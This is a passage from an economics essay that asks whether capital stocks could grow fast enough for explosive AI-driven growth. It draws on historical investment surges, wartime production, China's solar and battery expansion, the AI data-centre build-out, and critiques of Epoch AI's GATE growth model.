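Japan offers some evidence that adjustment costs are high. When expansion is expensive, firms can't build fast enough to compete away high profits. Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson estimate that Japanese businesses earned about 13% a year in 1966–70 after tax, depreciation and inflation, compared with about 6% in the United States. If adjustment costs explained the whole gap, and American firms had none, the last unit of capital in Japan would have cost about twice the normal price. At Japan's rate of investment, that implies an a of around 8 years.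 However, the Japanese government also restricted foreign investment and steered bank lending, which would have kept profits high in firms that couldn't get funds. The investment share took more than two decades to rise from 14% in 1950 to 40% in 1973. Installation problems don't last that long, so gradual changes in saving and finance seem a more likely explanation.

Sudden increases in investment had clearer effects. Allowing for 5% depreciation, South Korea's gross investment rose by 31% in 1977 and 33% in 1978, during a government drive to build heavy industry. China's rose by 31% in 1992 and 33% in 1993. These figures exclude inflation, so whole economies have increased the amount they build by nearly a third two years in a row. Neither country sustained that pace. Chinese consumer prices rose by 24% in 1994, the government tightened credit, and investment growth dropped to 11%. South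 Korean investment rose by 7% in 1979 and then fell by 13% in 1980, though higher oil prices and a political crisis contributed heavily to that decline.

In an economy growing at 30% a year, investment would have to grow this fast every year. The surges ended as one would expect if suppliers had run out of spare workers and plant. Automation would ease at least the shortage of workers. China's 2009 programme caused much less inflation, probably because the slump had left factories and builders idle, so it is weaker evidence of what an economy with little spare capacity could do.

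There is no evidence in these data of high, lasting adjustment costs at the speeds these countries reached. The fastest, Singapore in 1971, built new capital worth about 23% of its existing stock. For the stock to grow 30% a year with the same depreciation, new capital would have to equal 35% of the existing stock each year, which is higher than any rate in these data.

### Whether 30% is only a doubling away

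Erdil and Besiroglu base much of their confidence that capital could keep up on China, where growth was around 10% a year for a long period and around 15% in single years. They argue that explosive growth would therefore need "only" a doubling of the best rate, and that AI could help to install the capital. They admit that their detailed evidence on bottlenecks is somewhat ambiguous. Epoch AI is firmer in its summary of their paper, writing that arguments from limits on building up capital "do not seem to pan out".

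One weakness is that 10% and 15% are growth rates of output, which can grow quickly with little new capital. South Korea's output grew by 9.7% a year between 1960 and 1973 while its capital stock grew by only 3.9%, according to Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson. More workers, better equipment and higher productivity made up the difference. Using growth rates of capital instead doesn't weaken the argument. China's capital stock grew by 12.9% a year in its best decade, faster than the 10% Erdil and Besiroglu use, and Singapore's grew by nearly 18% in its best single year.

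A single good year is also a generous benchmark, though it suits Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year definition of explosive growth. The stricter ten-year test should be compared with China's best decade, and capital would then have to grow 2.3 times as fast. If we also count the work of replacing worn-out capital, the required increase is slightly under twofold if depreciation stays at 5% a year, and 2.2-fold if it rises to 10% in an economy full of robots.

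The most serious objection is that China could buy advanced machines abroad and pay for them by exporting clothes, toys and electronics, which the world as a whole can't do. Suppose a country builds capital as fast as China did and imports a fifth of its capital goods. If those imports stopped, its capital stock growth would fall from 12.9% to 9.3% until local firms learned to make the missing machines.

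Growth has been much slower when many countries expanded together. In the nine economies that Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson studied, capital stocks grew by between 3.0% and 8.5% a year in 1960–73, with most between 4% and 7%. World output grew by just under 5% a year during the post-war boom of 1950–73, its fastest sustained rate on record. Growth of 30% a year would be about six times as fast.

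But imports explain less of China's growth than of Singapore's. Well over half of Chinese investment was construction, which can't be imported, and by its fastest decade China was making most of its own machinery and exporting a good deal. The world as a whole grew more slowly partly because it saved less and because richer countries had less to gain from extra capital, so its slower growth isn't direct evidence that the world's machine makers were working at full capacity.

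China also drew hundreds of millions of workers off its farms. Such a shift raises growth, but not hugely. Inoue estimates that moving resources between sectors, mostly out of farming, added 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year to Japanese growth in the 1960s. A fully automated economy would have no farm workers to draw on, but it would not need them if it could build robots, so this difference from China matters little.

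China could copy factories that already existed elsewhere, as catching-up countries do. An automated economy would be in much the same position for its first few doublings, so this common reason for discounting China's record largely doesn't apply here. Binder's growth rates assume existing technology, so the builders would be copying plants that already worked. The main exception would be the robots, since nobody has yet run a factory that can do without any people.

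In other respects, automation would make fast building easier than it was for China. Chinese firms had to train engineers, site managers and welders while they built, and had far fewer experienced ones per project than firms in rich countries. AI could copy that experience at once. Diminishing returns lowered China's A even while its investment share was near its peak, and automation would stop that decline.

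But stopping the decline would only have kept China at 12% or 13%. The amount of new capital an economy builds each year relative to its existing stock has to double, which requires a higher saving rate, a higher A or both. With China's investment share of 43% and an A between 0.6 and 0.9, two or three times the present American level, the capital stock would grow by 21% to 34% a year before any allowance for longer delays or higher adjustment costs. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore right that 30% is not absurdly far from experience. China's example shows that a large country can save enough and that builders can add nearly a fifth to the capital stock every year for a decade, but it can't show that they could add a third or that the whole world could do so at once.

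## How fast single industries have expanded, from wartime factories to AI data centres

Many single industries and some small countries have added far more than a third to their capacity in a year, but no large economy has. Guyana's output grew by more than 60% in 2022, after an oil consortium brought in a second production ship from a yard in Singapore. An industry or a very small country can take steel, machines and skilled people from a much bigger economy around it, so the source of the inputs matters as much as the speed of the expansion.

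### American factories in the Second World War

The United States began to rearm in earnest in 1940. The figures below are rounded, and the doubling times are averages over each period.

| Product | Start | End | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,000 (1940) | 96,000 (1944) | 16-fold | 12 months |
| Merchant ships, deadweight tons | 1.1 million (1941) | 19 million (1943) | 17-fold | 6 months |
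| Machine tools | $440 million (1940) | $1.3 billion (1942) | 3-fold | 15 months |
| Aluminium, tonnes | 190,000 (1940) | 835,000 (1943) | 4.5-fold | 17 months |
| Synthetic rubber, tonnes | 8,000 (1941) | 760,000 (1944) | about 90-fold | 6 months |

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) reports similar speeds for other weapons. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and of tanks 4.5-fold, while Soviet tank output grew 1.9-fold.

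Most American aircraft in the Second World War came from new plants rather than converted car factories. Car makers did largely stop making cars, and built only 139 passenger cars in 1943, down from nearly four million in 1941. But factory space for aircraft, engines and propellers grew about 13-fold between 1940 and the end of 1943, nearly as much as the number of planes did. The new plants cost almost $4 billion, and the government paid for most of them. It also spent about $700 million on synthetic rubber after Japan cut off most of the natural supply.

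New plants were slow to reach full output. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, its huge bomber factory near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. The plant produced its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942 but didn't reach its intended rate of about one an hour until 1944.

Shipyards relied more on building faster. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about 240 days to build, and by 1943 the average was closer to 40 days. Each slipway could then launch several times as many ships, which probably explains more of the growth in output than the new slipways do. But quality suffered, and about a fifth of the welded merchant ships from these years developed fractures. A few broke in two.

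Wartime workers needed far fewer hours to build each ship or plane as they gained experience, but the economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell between 1941 and 1945. Firms were making unfamiliar products, changing designs repeatedly and waiting for scarce materials. The fall in productivity looks a good deal like an adjustment cost, and a count of finished bombers would not show it.

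Machine tools are the most relevant case for an economy that has to build its own machines. Makers tripled their output in two years, partly by adding shifts and subcontracting work. An automated plant that already runs day and night couldn't add shifts. The makers' sales then fell by more than half between 1942 and 1944, once the arms factories had their equipment.

### What the rest of the American economy did

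Real output grew by about 77% between 1940 and 1944, an average of 15% a year, and by 19% in the best year. Much of the extra output came from people who had been out of work. Unemployment fell from about 15% to 1%, the number of people in jobs or in uniform rose by more than a third, and the average factory week lengthened from 38 to 45 hours. The increase in the number of people, not counting the longer hours, accounts for more than half of the growth in output.

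Military spending rose from about 2% of output to more than 40%. Consumption fell from 69% of output to 48%, although official figures show that the amount consumed rose by about a tenth. The economic historian Robert Higgs disputes that rise, arguing that price controls, rationing and worse goods hid much of the true inflation. Either way, people gave up most of the extra consumption their higher earnings could have bought.

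Basic industries grew much more slowly than the factories they supplied. Between 1940 and 1944, steel output rose by a third, or 7.6% a year, and electricity generation rose by 61%, or 12.6% a year. The added steel made up only a quarter of 1944 output, and any further steel for war production had to come from civilian users, such as car makers and builders.

### Solar panels and batteries in China

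China recently expanded its solar panel and battery production rapidly without an idle workforce or wartime controls, though firms did have cheap loans and help from local governments. Its factories made about 125 gigawatts of solar panels in 2020 and 499 gigawatts in 2023, doubling output every 18 months. Production of batteries, mostly for electric cars, rose from about 83 gigawatt-hours in 2020 to 546 in 2022, doubling every nine months. The next doubling took two years.

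Nearly all this output came from new factories, which were cheap to build. The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese investment in solar manufacturing was a little over 50 billion dollars in the decade from 2011. That was tiny compared with China's other investment, so panel makers could double their orders for glass, steel and electricity without much effect on other buyers.

Inputs used mainly by these industries, however, became much more expensive for a time. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, cost about 60 yuan a kilogram in mid-2020 and about 300 in the summer of 2022. The price of lithium carbonate for batteries rose about tenfold between the start of 2021 and late 2022. Both prices then collapsed as new plants and mines opened, and by 2024 polysilicon was cheaper than before the boom. The high prices lasted only about two years, roughly as long as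 it took to build new supply.

The manufacturers eventually built too much. Panel prices fell by about half in 2023, many firms lost money, and growth in panel output dropped to 18% in 2024. But some of the fall in prices reflected a lasting drop in costs. According to 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), the cost of solar energy has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, the fourfold rise in output would by itself have cut costs by about 36%.

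### How fast robot production could grow

Robots matter more directly to an automated economy, but how fast their production has grown depends on the type. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months up to 2025, from a very small base, while output of industrial robot arms doubled only every eight years. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output had kept doubling every six months, they would have made about 21,000 in the first half of 2026, which is close to the lower of the two published counts.

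Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In the wartime cases they consider most comparable, the wartime shock multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For American fighter production, for example, the factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8. Applying the same range of multipliers to established robot types gives a doubling time of 10 to 16 months, or growth of 68% to 130% a year.

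This is a projection made with a rough method, not a trend. Applied to each product separately, the multipliers give doubling times from 8 months for drones to 20 months for robot arms. The choice of cases also matters, because historians tend to remember the surges that succeeded. Output of artillery shells in the United States and Europe grew only 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

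Denain and Rivière's second method estimates output from the supply of parts and factory capacity. Existing makers of precision gears, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if they served nobody else. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that demand from robots would barely affect the market. If demand for humanoids took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

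Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. A large economy could spare these resources, so the estimate is credible for robots, but we can infer little from it about steelworks or power stations. The estimate leaves out robots that build robots, so later growth could be faster.

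### The AI build-out as a live test

The current expansion of AI computing is the best documented of these surges. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold about 150,000 of them in the first quarter of 2023 and 690,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

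Some of this growth comes from better chips rather than more equipment. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the number of Google's AI chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled. Electric power is a better guide to the speed of physical building.

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at about 35 billion dollars.

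Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power every seven, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing power at these record sites therefore came from more electricity and the rest from more efficient chips.

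The next doubling may take longer. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record capacity for a single site will have taken about 16 months to double. A bigger project could still overtake it, but would have to start soon if construction takes almost two years.

### Capital growth above 30% a year

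Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about 227 billion dollars on capital in 2024. Windfall Trust gives 380 billion for 2025 and forecasts 755 billion for 2026 and 1.09 trillion for 2027. If the 2026 forecast holds, their spending will have doubled about every 14 months since 2024.

These figures, combined with Wachter and Wachter's starting point of 620 billion dollars of capital in 2022 and their 25% depreciation rate, give a rough estimate of how fast the firms' capital stock has grown. If spending in 2023 only replaced what wore out, which is about right, the stock grew by 12% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and will grow by about 59% in 2026. A capital stock approaching a trillion dollars has therefore passed the threshold for explosive growth. However, the estimate uses current prices, and the spending includes Amazon's warehouses and much else unrelated to AI.

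The firms are also finding it harder to fund investment from their own cash. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares, or have someone else own the buildings.

### Which parts were scarce

An advanced AI chip needs three specialised inputs: a logic chip to do the calculations, fast memory stacked beside it, and a packaging process that joins the two. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's supply of advanced logic.

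AI chip designers could get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers, but getting more packaging required building new lines. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Capacity grew nearly fivefold, doubling every 11 months, and almost all of the increase was new capacity rather than capacity diverted from other uses.

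Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that memory then replaced it, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Memory makers also converted lines from ordinary memory to AI memory, so part of the increase in AI memory output meant less memory for phones and laptops.

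According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and logic 13%. So roughly a seventh of the cost was for inputs mostly diverted from other uses, and another seventh was for inputs from new production lines. Most of the rest was for memory, which came from both diversion and new lines.

Much of the equipment for American data centres comes from abroad. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that imports of computers and parts offset much of the investment boom's contribution to GDP in some quarters. Equipment imported from Mexico also depends on Asian parts. Apricitas reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan had quadrupled within a year because Mexican factories were assembling computers around Taiwanese chips. The United States has in effect relied on the capital goods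 industries of Taiwan and South Korea to expand its data centres.

### What faster building did to prices

If adjustment costs were high, prices should have risen steeply. With quadratic costs and an adjustment-cost parameter *a* of 2 years, the five firms' average cost per unit of capital would be about 47% higher in 2026 than at their 2022 pace. If *a* were 10 years, it would be 131% higher.

Up to 2025 there was little sign of either. The four chip designers' spending on components rose from 22 to 52 billion dollars between 2024 and 2025, while average packaging capacity about doubled. Allowing for a slight fall in their share of that capacity, they spent perhaps 15% to 30% more per packaged wafer. Much of the increase paid for extra memory in each chip, not higher prices.

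Memory prices then jumped. Reuters reported that Samsung raised the contract price of a common 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 to $239 between September and November 2025. The module is ordinary server memory, so buyers with no interest in AI also paid the higher price. The increase is consistent with TechInsights' finding that higher prices, rather than larger quantities, drove most of the growth in chip sales in 2026.

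Power equipment is even scarcer. The American utility NextEra completed a gas-fired plant in 2022 for $785 a kilowatt. Its head, John Ketchum, said in 2025 that a similar plant would now cost $2,400 a kilowatt. By the end of that year, the turbine maker GE Vernova had sold nearly all its production slots through 2028. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that large transformers took more than two years to arrive in 2025 and cost 77% more than in 2019, while general inflation over that period was about 25%.

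This matters little to data-centre builders. New Carlisle cost about 32,000 dollars per kilowatt, mostly for chips, so an extra 1,600 dollars per kilowatt for a gas plant adds only 5%. This is one reason developers of the largest projects can plan to bypass the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since 2021, and finds that developers of the biggest intend to build and run their own power plants.

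Higher turbine prices would hurt a whole economy more than they hurt AI firms. In the earlier example with only machines and energy, tripling the number of machines needed to build a power plant would cut growth from 0.40 to 0.10. That overstates the effect, because much of the higher price of turbines is profit for their makers rather than extra steel or labour. Still, AI firms can pay almost any price for electricity because it is a small part of their costs, which wouldn't be true of an economy made up mostly of factories and smelters.

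Firms also pay a premium to get computing power at short notice. Before Anthropic went public, Fortune (2026) warned that short-term leases could expose the company to sudden cost increases. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of 567 million dollars on revenue of 17 billion, after a profit the quarter before. In its securities filing, the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of that extra cost is a transfer to whoever owned the chips, like the turbine makers' profits.

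Overall, these price increases seem to fit a = 2 better than a = 10. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the cost per calculation is falling, and a chip that is twice as good at the same price may still carry a large premium. Power equipment prices are probably more reliable evidence because the products improve slowly, and they are less encouraging than chip prices.

### Neighbours

Data centre builders need some things they can't buy, such as local consent. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, in ten states by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

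So far the votes have mostly decided where companies build rather than how much, which fits Binder's argument that builders will move to wherever they are welcome. But investment in AI computing has already provoked organised resistance, even though it was only 1.4% of American output at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If an economy doubled its factories, mines and power stations every two or three years, far more people would have reason to object, and builders would have fewer empty counties to move to.

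### How far diversion can go

An industry can't grow rapidly for long by diverting resources from the rest of the economy, however large that economy is. If an industry starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while total output stays constant, it reaches 32% after five years and would need all of the economy's output before the end of the seventh. The American war economy came close to this kind of limit. Military spending's share of output doubled more than four times in four years, which left little more to divert.

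AI has more room to grow faster than the economy, but not for decades. If the share of American output going to AI computing doubled every 14 months from 1.4%, it would reach 13%, as much as all investment in buildings, equipment and housing, by about the end of 2029. After that, AI spending could outgrow the economy only if Americans consumed less or imported more, unless AI had by then sped up growth in the whole economy.

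How much of each surge came from diversion depends on how far back along the supply chain one looks. These are rough judgements based on the figures above:

| Input | Growth | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Factory space for American aircraft, 1940–43 | 13-fold | New plants |
| American steel, 1940–44 | 1.3-fold | Diversion from civilian users |
| Chinese solar panel output, 2020–23 | 4-fold | New plants |
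| Packaging for AI chips, 2023–25 | 5-fold | New lines |
| Advanced logic for AI chips | Still only 12% of world supply in 2025 | Diversion from phones and computers |

Most of the capacity close to the final product was new, but most of the capacity further up the supply chain already existed and had been used for other things. This included capacity in steel and logic chips, and the machines and builders needed for the new factories. Edgerton's machinery booms also benefited from existing capacity, since buyers could draw on idle plants and imports.

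The new capacity is still good evidence for fast growth. In an economy growing at 30% a year, each industry has to double only every 2.6 years. Output of every product in the wartime table doubled in less than a year and a half, even though the workers had to be trained first. Making planes, panels or packaged chips does not seem to require a slower pace, but it is unclear whether the industries at the base of the supply chain could keep up.

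The war is weaker evidence of how fast an industry can expand than it seems, because steel's slow growth was partly a choice. Building a steelworks uses steel for a year or two before the plant produces any, and American planners held back some steel expansion in 1942 because they needed the metal immediately for ships and tanks. Tanks are the sensible choice for a country that expects to fight for three years, but a country that wanted the largest possible economy in ten years would build the steelworks.

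China's steel output quadrupled between 2002 and 2012, growing by about 15% a year. Its electricity output tripled over the same decade, growing by about 12% a year. No large country has expanded these industries much faster for a decade, and both rates are at most half of what explosive growth would need.

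## Growth models that include delays and adjustment costs

In a real economy, all these limits would act at once and affect one another. Expensive chips would slow automation, slower automation would leave less output to invest, and lower returns would discourage saving. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, is one of the most detailed attempts to simulate the whole process.

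### How GATE works

In the simulation, investment pays for computing hardware and for research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing trains AI systems and the rest runs them. With more training, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The number of "digital workers" on each of those tasks equals the computing available for it divided by the computing needed to match one person. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

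The production function resembles Erdil and Besiroglu's, with an exponent of 0.35 on ordinary capital and 0.65 on labour. Labour combines many complementary tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. The model assumes that technology outside AI never improves. Once AI can do every task, labour accumulates as capital does, and the economy grows at the rate g = sA − δ, less adjustment costs.

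An imaginary planner who foresees the whole future divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and the two kinds of research to maximize the value of consumption over time to a typical household. By default, impatience is 5% a year and η is 1.45. With these values, the Ramsey rule implies that a return of 0.59 leads to growth of 0.37 a year, slightly above the 0.33 implied by Binder's preferences.

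### What haste costs in GATE

For ordinary capital, GATE uses the quadratic cost formula described earlier, with a = 1 year by default and a range of 0.5 to 2 years. The value of 2 years that seemed sensible and slightly cautious for ordinary firms is at the top of that range. Epoch AI cites Groth (2005), who estimated a at roughly 1 to 3 years from British data for 1970–2000, and a later study by Groth and Khan with estimates from about 0.1 to 10.

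Computing hardware has a steeper formula. If V is the value of the existing hardware at current prices and I is the value of the year's additions at the same prices, then

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{V}{\chi a}\left[\left(1+\frac{aI}{V}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

For AI chips, Epoch AI sets the exponent χ to 4, with a range of 3 to 5, and a to 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4. It argues that these chips depend on advanced lithography, packaging and specialised chemicals, so buyers who want more quickly have to pay a large premium. The 2 years come from VerWey's construction times for chip plants. Epoch AI has no comparable data for the exponent and assumes only that it should be well above the 2 used for ordinary capital.

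The table shows the average cost of new capital as a multiple of its normal price, at the default settings.

| Yearly additions as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 39 |

A capital stock that doubles in a year through continuous growth needs additions of about 69% of its size, plus replacements. GATE's depreciation rates are 6.5% for ordinary capital and 30% for computing hardware. At these rates, doubling costs 38% more than the normal price for ordinary capital and almost ten times the normal price for computing hardware. If additions are 100% of the stock instead, the settings in Epoch AI's ranges give costs of 1.25 to 2 times the normal price for ordinary capital and 2.3 to 156 times for computing hardware.

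The paper's illustration of these costs appears to be wrong. It says that if a is 1 year and spending equals the whole capital stock, adjustment costs absorb about 70% of the money. Under the quadratic formula, they absorb 27% and about 73% becomes capital, so Epoch AI may have mistaken the share that becomes capital for the share lost.

The computing formula also fits recent experience badly. If the stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, the default settings imply that buyers pay 14 times the normal price. GATE's normal price is already high because it is based on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $40,000. Buyers have paid more for memory and some other components, but nothing close to 14 times the normal price. So if GATE's growth forecasts are too fast, the cost of computing hardware is probably not the reason.

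GATE does not include a separate construction delay. It uses VerWey's construction times only to set the cost of investing quickly, so a planner who pays enough can get chips almost immediately. The simulation starts at the beginning of 2025. Chip plants begun then would have opened between summer 2026 and early 2027, too late to contribute much to the growth the model projects for 2027.

### The default path

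In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it can do about 50% to 70%. Epoch AI's announcement of the model gives growth rates of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% during automation, which lasts roughly a decade.

Ordinary capital contributes very little to the early growth in the simulation, which starts with about $450 trillion of ordinary capital and yearly output of $110 trillion. If half of output were invested in ordinary capital, the stock would grow by about 5% a year after depreciation and adjustment costs, adding less than two percentage points to output growth. For output to grow by 23%, the labour input would have to rise by about a third in one year. The extra digital workers would have to be productive with hardly any more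 tools, vehicles or buildings than the economy already had. This is a weakness of the simulation, and Erdil and Besiroglu's digital-worker formula shares it.

For the same reason, higher adjustment costs for ordinary capital would barely change the early path. In this example, raising a from 1 year to 2 would lower output growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

Potlogea and Ho left adjustment costs at their default values and tested three other obstacles: the planner undervalued research by a factor of ten, investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and people who lost their tasks to AI could never switch to others. With all three in place, output grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

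This is a weaker test than it looks, because none of the three obstacles could have changed the growth rate the economy eventually approaches. AI always learns to do everything in these runs, so the investors' doubts prove wrong. Workers' difficulty in changing tasks stops mattering when there are no tasks left for them. Undervaluing research only slows progress towards the same upper limits on the efficiency of chips and algorithms. The obstacles can change when explosive growth begins and how fast the economy grows before then, but they can't prevent it.

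Adjustment costs for ordinary capital, by contrast, lower growth permanently. In the earlier example, where resources for investment equal half the capital stock, with GATE's depreciation rate, growth is 47% a year if a is 0.5 years, 42% if a is 1 and 35% if a is 2. Growth therefore stays explosive throughout GATE's range for a, at least if all capital is ordinary.

High computing costs would mainly cause a delay. Growing the stock of hardware at a continuous rate of 0.30 would raise its price to 4.7 times the normal level. But at the start of the simulation, better chips and better algorithms cut the cost of computing at continuous rates of 27.5% and 70% a year, which together would offset a 4.7-fold price in about 19 months. The higher price would have a lasting effect only once chips and algorithms had stopped improving.

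In the very long run, growth in GATE fades whatever the adjustment costs are. Because computers give off heat, the model limits usable computing to what 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. That is about a billion times as much as the initial investment of $200 billion a year would buy at normal prices. Once computing reaches this limit, the digital workforce can't keep growing, and diminishing returns to capital set in again.

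### Spending a quarter of world output on AI

GATE's planner would have spent 25 trillion dollars on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about 380 billion dollars on capital of all kinds that year. When the model included investor doubt and undervalued research, the planner still spent about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho argue that full automation would let AI capture much of the world's wage bill, about 50 trillion dollars a year, which could justify huge upfront investments to automate sooner. They take the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

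The steep cost formula does not restrain GATE's planner much. Under that formula, if the world had $500 billion of AI hardware and spent $10 trillion on more, it would get hardware worth only about $640 billion at normal prices and lose the other 94% of the money to adjustment costs. A planner who spends so much must either expect extraordinary gains from automating slightly sooner or have too much confidence in those gains. GATE's planner does both, because the default run treats it as certain that more computing will lead to full automation.

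### What the reviewers criticised

In a review that Epoch AI commissioned, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of chips and algorithms but called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of them. His main concern was that GATE uses a single fixed number for how well AI and people complement each other. In practice the relationship would probably change. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that person, and such a shift could alter the model's results considerably.

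Golub also objected to describing digital workers as something an economy accumulates. Firms can switch copies of an AI on and off, while the hardware and the algorithms accumulate.

A central complaint in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025) is that GATE treats all physical capital outside computing as the same, so it assumes that today's trucks and workshops are as useful to digital workers as to people. Benzell argues that full automation would require replacing most of that capital with a different kind. Fradkin compares the task to electrifying the world's cars, which is far from complete. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out robots and lets software alone replace people at every task.

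Both economists put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Even with the most cautious settings that Epoch AI's online version allows, they got growth of 10% in 2030. They think a useful planning tool should at least be able to show a world in which growth doesn't take off. Benzell would also replace the planner with a saving rate that users set, because a typical household can't represent how governments and the distribution of income affect saving.

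The guide to the online version warns that the numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. It adds that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and advises users to change a setting slightly to see whether a strange result persists. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the 23% figure far too aggressive.

Their conclusion is more modest than the simulation's results. They find it hard to defend near-certainty in either direction, such as putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. That seems right, but GATE supports it less strongly than they suggest. Benzell and Fradkin's experiments show that much of the model's apparent robustness comes from the settings users are allowed to choose. The model provides better evidence that waiting, doubt and retraining wouldn't permanently hold back a fully automated economy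 than it does that ordinary capital could expand fast enough.

### When growth keeps accelerating

GATE leaves out the possibility that AI might improve technology in general, which is one of the strongest reasons to expect faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which research in each sector also makes research in other sectors more productive. Two feedback loops drive growth in this economy. Better technology speeds up further research (the technological loop), and higher output pays for more research (the economic loop).

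They call growth "explosive" if the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is a different test from passing 30% a year. This happens if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the growth rate becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration.

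Slow or expensive investment would weaken the economic loop but not the part of the technological loop that runs on existing computers. The simpler models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) hold computing fixed, so AI improves only through better algorithms, and adjustment costs for new hardware do not affect the speed or timing of progress. In a later model, the economy can spend output on more computing, so the cost and delay of building hardware would matter. If investment is slow or expensive, algorithms could still improve very quickly while factories and power plants grow much more slowly.

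A small example shows how adjustment costs affect accelerating growth. Suppose that doubling the capital stock raises output by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2, because the richer economy also pays for better technology. Output is then proportional to capital to the power 1.2. Without adjustment costs, if the capital stock starts out growing at 0.30 a year and nothing wears out, its growth rate becomes infinite after about 17 years. With quadratic adjustment costs and a = 2 years, this takes about 29 years. Growth still accelerates because investing more always builds more, even at rising prices.

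A fixed delay prevents the growth rate from becoming infinite at any particular date, however strong the feedback. If every project takes one year, the capital that enters service this year depends only on last year's output, which was finite. Even a short unavoidable delay, such as the time concrete needs to harden, therefore rules out a literal singularity, although growth can still far exceed 30% a year and keep rising without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delay doesn't rule out a singularity, because a few projects always finish almost immediately.

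### When people keep some of the tasks

In other models, growth is slower because AI never learns to do every task. Economists such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that improve slowest "weak links". In a passage that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, Jones writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

GATE's own formula for combining tasks shows how strong this limit is. Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, with as many digital workers as anyone could want, and people move freely to the remaining tasks. At GATE's default setting, the labour input can then rise by at most a factor of

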